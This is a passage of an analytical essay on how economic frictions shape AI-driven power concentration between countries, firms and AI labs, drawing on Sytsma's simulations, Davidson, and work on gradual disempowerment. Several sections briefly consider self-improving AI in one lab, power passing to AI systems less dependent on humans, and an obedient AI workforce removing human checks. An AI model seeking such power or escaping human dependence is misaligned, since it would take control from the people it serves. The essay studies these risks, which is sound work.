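yearly change in technology gap = *a* × technology gap + *β* × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = *ρ* × technology gap − *d* × deployment gap − a penalty if hardware falls short

yearly change in hardware gap = *μ* × income gap − *h* × hardware gap

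income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

All gaps are on a logarithmic scale. The most important number is *a*. If it is negative, copying erodes the leader's technological advantage. If it is positive, better AI helps build better AI, and the lead grows by itself.

A lead can also grow when *a* is negative, because better AI gets used more and wider use yields data that improve it further. Suppose copying and saturation each shrink their respective gaps by 20% a year. The lead grows if *β* × *ρ* exceeds 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. With *β* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.3, the product is 0.03 and the follower catches up. If *ρ* is 0.5, the product is 0.05 and the lead grows. Frictions in the leader's economy lower *ρ*, since slow firms don't use AI much more when it improves, so this feedback loop may never start if those frictions are heavy. If chips are scarce, a similar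 loop can run through hardware, as the richer bloc spends its extra income on more data centres.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of the model, each covering 20 years, with most parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. He varied how long the leader's head start lasted and how quickly investment followed productivity. In the fast case, firms almost immediately build the extra factories and offices that higher productivity justifies. In the slow case, scarce finance and slow organisations hold them back.

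| Head start | Gap closes, fast capital | Gap closes, slow capital | 100-fold income gap, fast capital | 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In this model, friction delays extreme outcomes more than it prevents them. The follower catches up in about 20% of runs whatever the speed of capital. With a 12-month head start, slow capital cuts the share of runs that reach a 100-fold income gap from 56.6% to 45.6%. But the share in which the gap is still widening and hasn't reached 100-fold rises from 22.8% to 34.4%.

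These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*. The simulations draw *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs assume AI that improves itself, and the upper end of that range has no historical precedent. Self-improving AI is present in 96% of the runs that reach a 100-fold gap. By my arithmetic, about 78% of the runs with self-improving AI reach that gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who gave self-improving AI of this kind a 10% chance would therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time, instead of the 51% in the simulations.

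The model also omits most of the frictions that matter for AI. Slow capital in the model affects both blocs equally, and Sytsma assumes that workers and capital are already in the right firms within each bloc. He notes that regulation and organisational inertia could leave a large gap between what AI could do and what it does. The model has no equivalent of Harbour, the accounting firm that couldn't hire, so it is little help in analysing a country whose frictions are much heavier than its rival's.

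Sytsma examines frictions that a rival imposes on purpose in more detail. He reran the simulations that had ended in a 100-fold gap, this time with a follower that acts once the leader is five times as rich, for example by restricting the leader's supply of chips and slowing its construction of data centres. A medium-strength package of such measures kept the gap below 100-fold in 67.5% of the reruns without self-improving AI, but in only 6.2% of those with it. Acting earlier generally worked better than acting more forcefully later.

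### Where the frictions bite

Suppose a country that leads in AI produces a quarter of world output, as America does. Without frictions, AI would let it grow at 12% a year and the rest of the world at 10%. Heavy frictions cut those rates to 5% and 4%. The leader's share of world output after 20 years depends on who has the frictions:

| Where frictions bite | Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Leader's share after 20 years |
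|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 12% | 10% | 32% |
| In all countries alike | 5% | 4% | 29% |
| Mainly in followers | 12% | 4% | 59% |
| Mainly in the leader | 5% | 10% | 12% |

The growth rates are invented and stay constant, so the table leaves out Davidson's superexponential growth, which would magnify the differences.

Frictions that all countries share tend to keep power spread out. If every government required years of road tests before robots could drive lorries, and similar tests before they could build houses or nurse patients, growth would rise slowly everywhere and a follower two years behind would lose little. By the lag formula given earlier, a two-year delay lowers its income by 27% if AI adds 16 points to growth, but by only 8% if AI adds 4. This holds only if the rules make growth rise more slowly. If they postponed the same boom by five years in every country, the gap would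 be just as large when the boom came.

Frictions concentrate power in the leading country when they fall mainly on followers. Suppose American banks, hauliers and hospitals hand most of their work to AI, while in other countries banks lend only against property, licences keep new firms out, and the state buys from companies its ministers know. On the figures in the table, the leader produces more than half of the world's output after 15 years, and so passes Davidson's threshold for outgrowing the rest. The leader doesn't need to keep its AI secret, because followers can buy the same AI and still can't use it well. Followers could prevent this by reforming their own economies, whereas they have no say over the leader's export controls.

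If the country leading in AI has heavier frictions than others, power spreads, at least at first. Suppose American companies have the best AI, but lawsuits delay power lines and factories in Ohio for ten years. The companies sell instead to customers in Germany, Brazil and the Gulf states, and those countries build the robots and tax the factories. This is Davidson's argument about diffusion, with American lawsuits adding to the effect. But power disperses only if many countries benefit. Davidson suggests that China could end up with more than half of world output if the most advanced AI needed a huge industrial build-up, and frictions in America would make that more likely.

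AI laboratories may also escape the frictions that slow everyone else. A lab needs no licence to run experiments on its own models, and it can use a new model in its research as soon as it is ready. Two years after automating its research, a company might have AI that can out-plan any government department, while hospitals and builders are still negotiating trials of an older model. If national output were still growing at 2%, politicians who watch the economic statistics would see nothing unusual. Countries' shares of world output would look as they would if frictions were equal everywhere, but capability would be concentrated in one company.

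This is the most worrying of the four patterns, because slow adoption hides the change and also leaves everyone else without equally good AI. Open models trail the best released models by months, and they help only if the labs release their best models. Slow adoption also limits a lab's power, though, because it reduces the revenue the lab needs for chips. In Sytsma's model, too, a technological lead produces less extra income if the leader can't deploy its AI. But a lab whose AI improved itself would need customers much less, and investors might pay for the chips in advance.

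### Protected firms and AI companies

Within a country, frictions affect whether the gains from AI go to customers, established firms or the companies that make the AI. In the earlier example of a $100 product, AI does $60 worth of the work for $6, which saves $54 a unit. If the firms that make the product compete, the price falls and customers get the saving. If licences protect those firms, the price stays near $100 and their owners keep the saving. But if only one company sells AI that is good enough, it can charge nearly $60 instead of $6 and take almost all of the saving from the protected firms. Davidson makes the same point about German manufacturers buying American AI.

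Protecting incumbents therefore spreads power in one sense. A country with a thousand licensed accountancy firms, hospital groups and regional builders has many owners with money and lobbyists, none of whom dominates. They may resist an AI company that tries to replace them. But customers pay too much, output grows slowly, and the same lobbyists can help keep out better firms.

So far, larger firms seem to have gained more from AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites research by Babina and colleagues, who found that American firms investing more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value. The gains went mostly to larger firms, and industries became more concentrated. This fits the last section's finding that large workplaces accounted for all of America's lead in AI use. But large firms can also afford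 more specialists and have more data, so their size may matter more than any protection from competition.

Concentration among the AI companies themselves could matter more. One of the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, lists ways in which established labs can hold back new ones. They can tie up the chip supply, bundle AI with products that customers already use, shape technical standards to suit themselves and sue over patents. Companies create these frictions themselves, and they keep newcomers out just as licence requirements do.

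Removing frictions can concentrate power too. Big organisations waste effort passing information between departments, which is one reason a single firm doesn't run everything. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that AI makes it easier to extract value from information and makes capital more important, so larger pools of money under fewer decision-makers will earn more than smaller ones. At the extreme, investors would pool as much capital as possible and hand control to a few people or AI agents. This is a prediction, and the small AI-native startups described earlier suggest the opposite. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts both effects, with more concentration in some industries and more competition in others.

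Davidson thinks it is unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need to be the only one with the best AI, and then to own more than half of the world's productive capital, which he puts at about $400 trillion, before its rivals caught up. No company today earns as much as 1% of world output, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours.

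Suppose it bought $1 trillion of robots and factories and had nine months left. Its capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the growth would take nearly nine years. He later added that AI which had already gone through a burst of self-improvement might make capital grow faster.

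Physical frictions are the main obstacle to an AI company concentrating power. The company can bypass a slow bank by offering loans itself, and it can quickly bypass a slow software firm. But to bypass slow mines, ports and electricity grids, it has to build its own, and it needs more land and more permission each time it doubles its industrial capacity. Governments would have strong reasons to step in, because that much industry could also make weapons. However, a company can coordinate its sales more easily than a country can, so it would be less likely to sell rivals the technology they need to catch up.

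### Whether being needed protects people

A more hopeful view of frictions is that they keep people necessary. Every rule, bottleneck or slow organisation that requires human workers leaves those workers with some bargaining power. In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us", as nations that educated their citizens and gave them a vote built stronger economies and armies.

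*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, describes what might happen once the economy no longer needs human labour. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. Workers spend that money, so companies make what workers want. Workers can also strike, and governments depend on their taxes. If AI did the work, income would go to whoever owned the AI, and all these sources of influence would weaken together. People might still be well off through shares or state benefits, but they would have less and less say in what the economy did.

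On this argument, frictions delay the concentration of power. The weak-link models strengthen this case. In the $100 example with fixed proportions, the part AI can't do ends up accounting for 87% of spending, so the people who do that part would earn a larger share of income than before. A law requiring a human signature has a similar effect.

Ordinary employment rules, by contrast, may give firms a reason to replace people with AI sooner. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that human labour comes with minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes, whereas AI faces few equivalent costs.

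Critics doubt that people will keep their bargaining power just because the economy needs them. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* accepts that some human work would stay valuable but points out that this doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the profits. If the scarce 87% goes to a few thousand licence-holders while everyone else competes for the remaining jobs, most people have lost their bargaining power even though the economy still needs humans. Serfdom also hardened in eastern Europe after the Black Death, even though labour was scarce.

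Others think the protection would be temporary. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models trade between people and an AI that steadily becomes less dependent on them, and finds that the AI's gains from trade fall to zero as the dependence ends. Laws could still protect people, but someone has to enforce them, and if that is another AI, the outcome depends on whether it cares about people. The paper is about power passing to AI systems, but its reasoning also applies to a small group of people who own such systems.

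*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, compares such owners to the rulers of oil states, who can neglect schools because their revenue comes from oil. One reader disputed the usual account of oil states, and another found the scenario implausible. The reply was that the essays describe a type of pressure that could operate in many scenarios, not one particular future. That weakens the objection about plausibility, but if oil doesn't corrupt governments in the way the essays assume, the analogy gives little support to the idea that AI revenue would.

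Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better, as if people would watch their influence disappear without organising. He expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems, and he thinks fear of what is coming could cause upheaval before AI itself does. Strikes, bans and boycotts are frictions too, and people would have most reason to use them while employers still needed their work. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed, and he offers his historical comparisons only to suggest possibilities.

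The need for workers therefore looks like a temporary protection that works better where people can already vote, strike and change employers. While this protection lasts, it would be safest to secure those rights in ways that don't depend on workers being needed, such as broad ownership of AI companies or independent courts.

### Economic weight and coercion

A country that produces most of the world's output can't necessarily tell other countries what to do. Sytsma says that calling an economic advantage decisive is "not a claim about coercive dominance", since the power to dominate is separate from the intention to use it. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, but its nuclear weapons make it hard to coerce. American-owned factories in Germany are still on German land, where the German government can tax them. Kokotajlo finds this less comforting, because European empires also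 built railways and mines on other people's land, often through what looked like ordinary trade.

A country with a large economic lead can choose to convert it into military strength, and its rivals may act before they know whether it will. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between America and China as a game in which cooperation brings both sides the most growth. In a single round, however, each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly and can punish sabotage, so they may do better than the single-round game suggests. But if Root is right about the incentives, rivals are unlikely to accept the smooth 20-year divergence in Sytsma's simulations without responding. Frictions that kept the gap small would also make each side less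 afraid of the other, and so less tempted to strike early.

80,000 Hours distinguishes between a group growing rich enough to ignore a country's institutions and a group seizing those institutions by force. The two can reinforce each other. Slow adoption delays the first, because getting rich from AI requires customers. But a coup requires control of soldiers or whatever replaces them, which a group could gain in a poor, stagnant economy as well as in a booming one.

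Large undertakings have always needed the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and any of them could have refused. An AI workforce that obeyed one person would remove that check, and its loss would matter most in the armed forces. Requiring a human officer to approve each use of force slows the adoption of AI, just as requiring an accountant to sign each set of accounts does. The accounting rule mostly costs money, but the military rule also preserves the chance that an officer will refuse.
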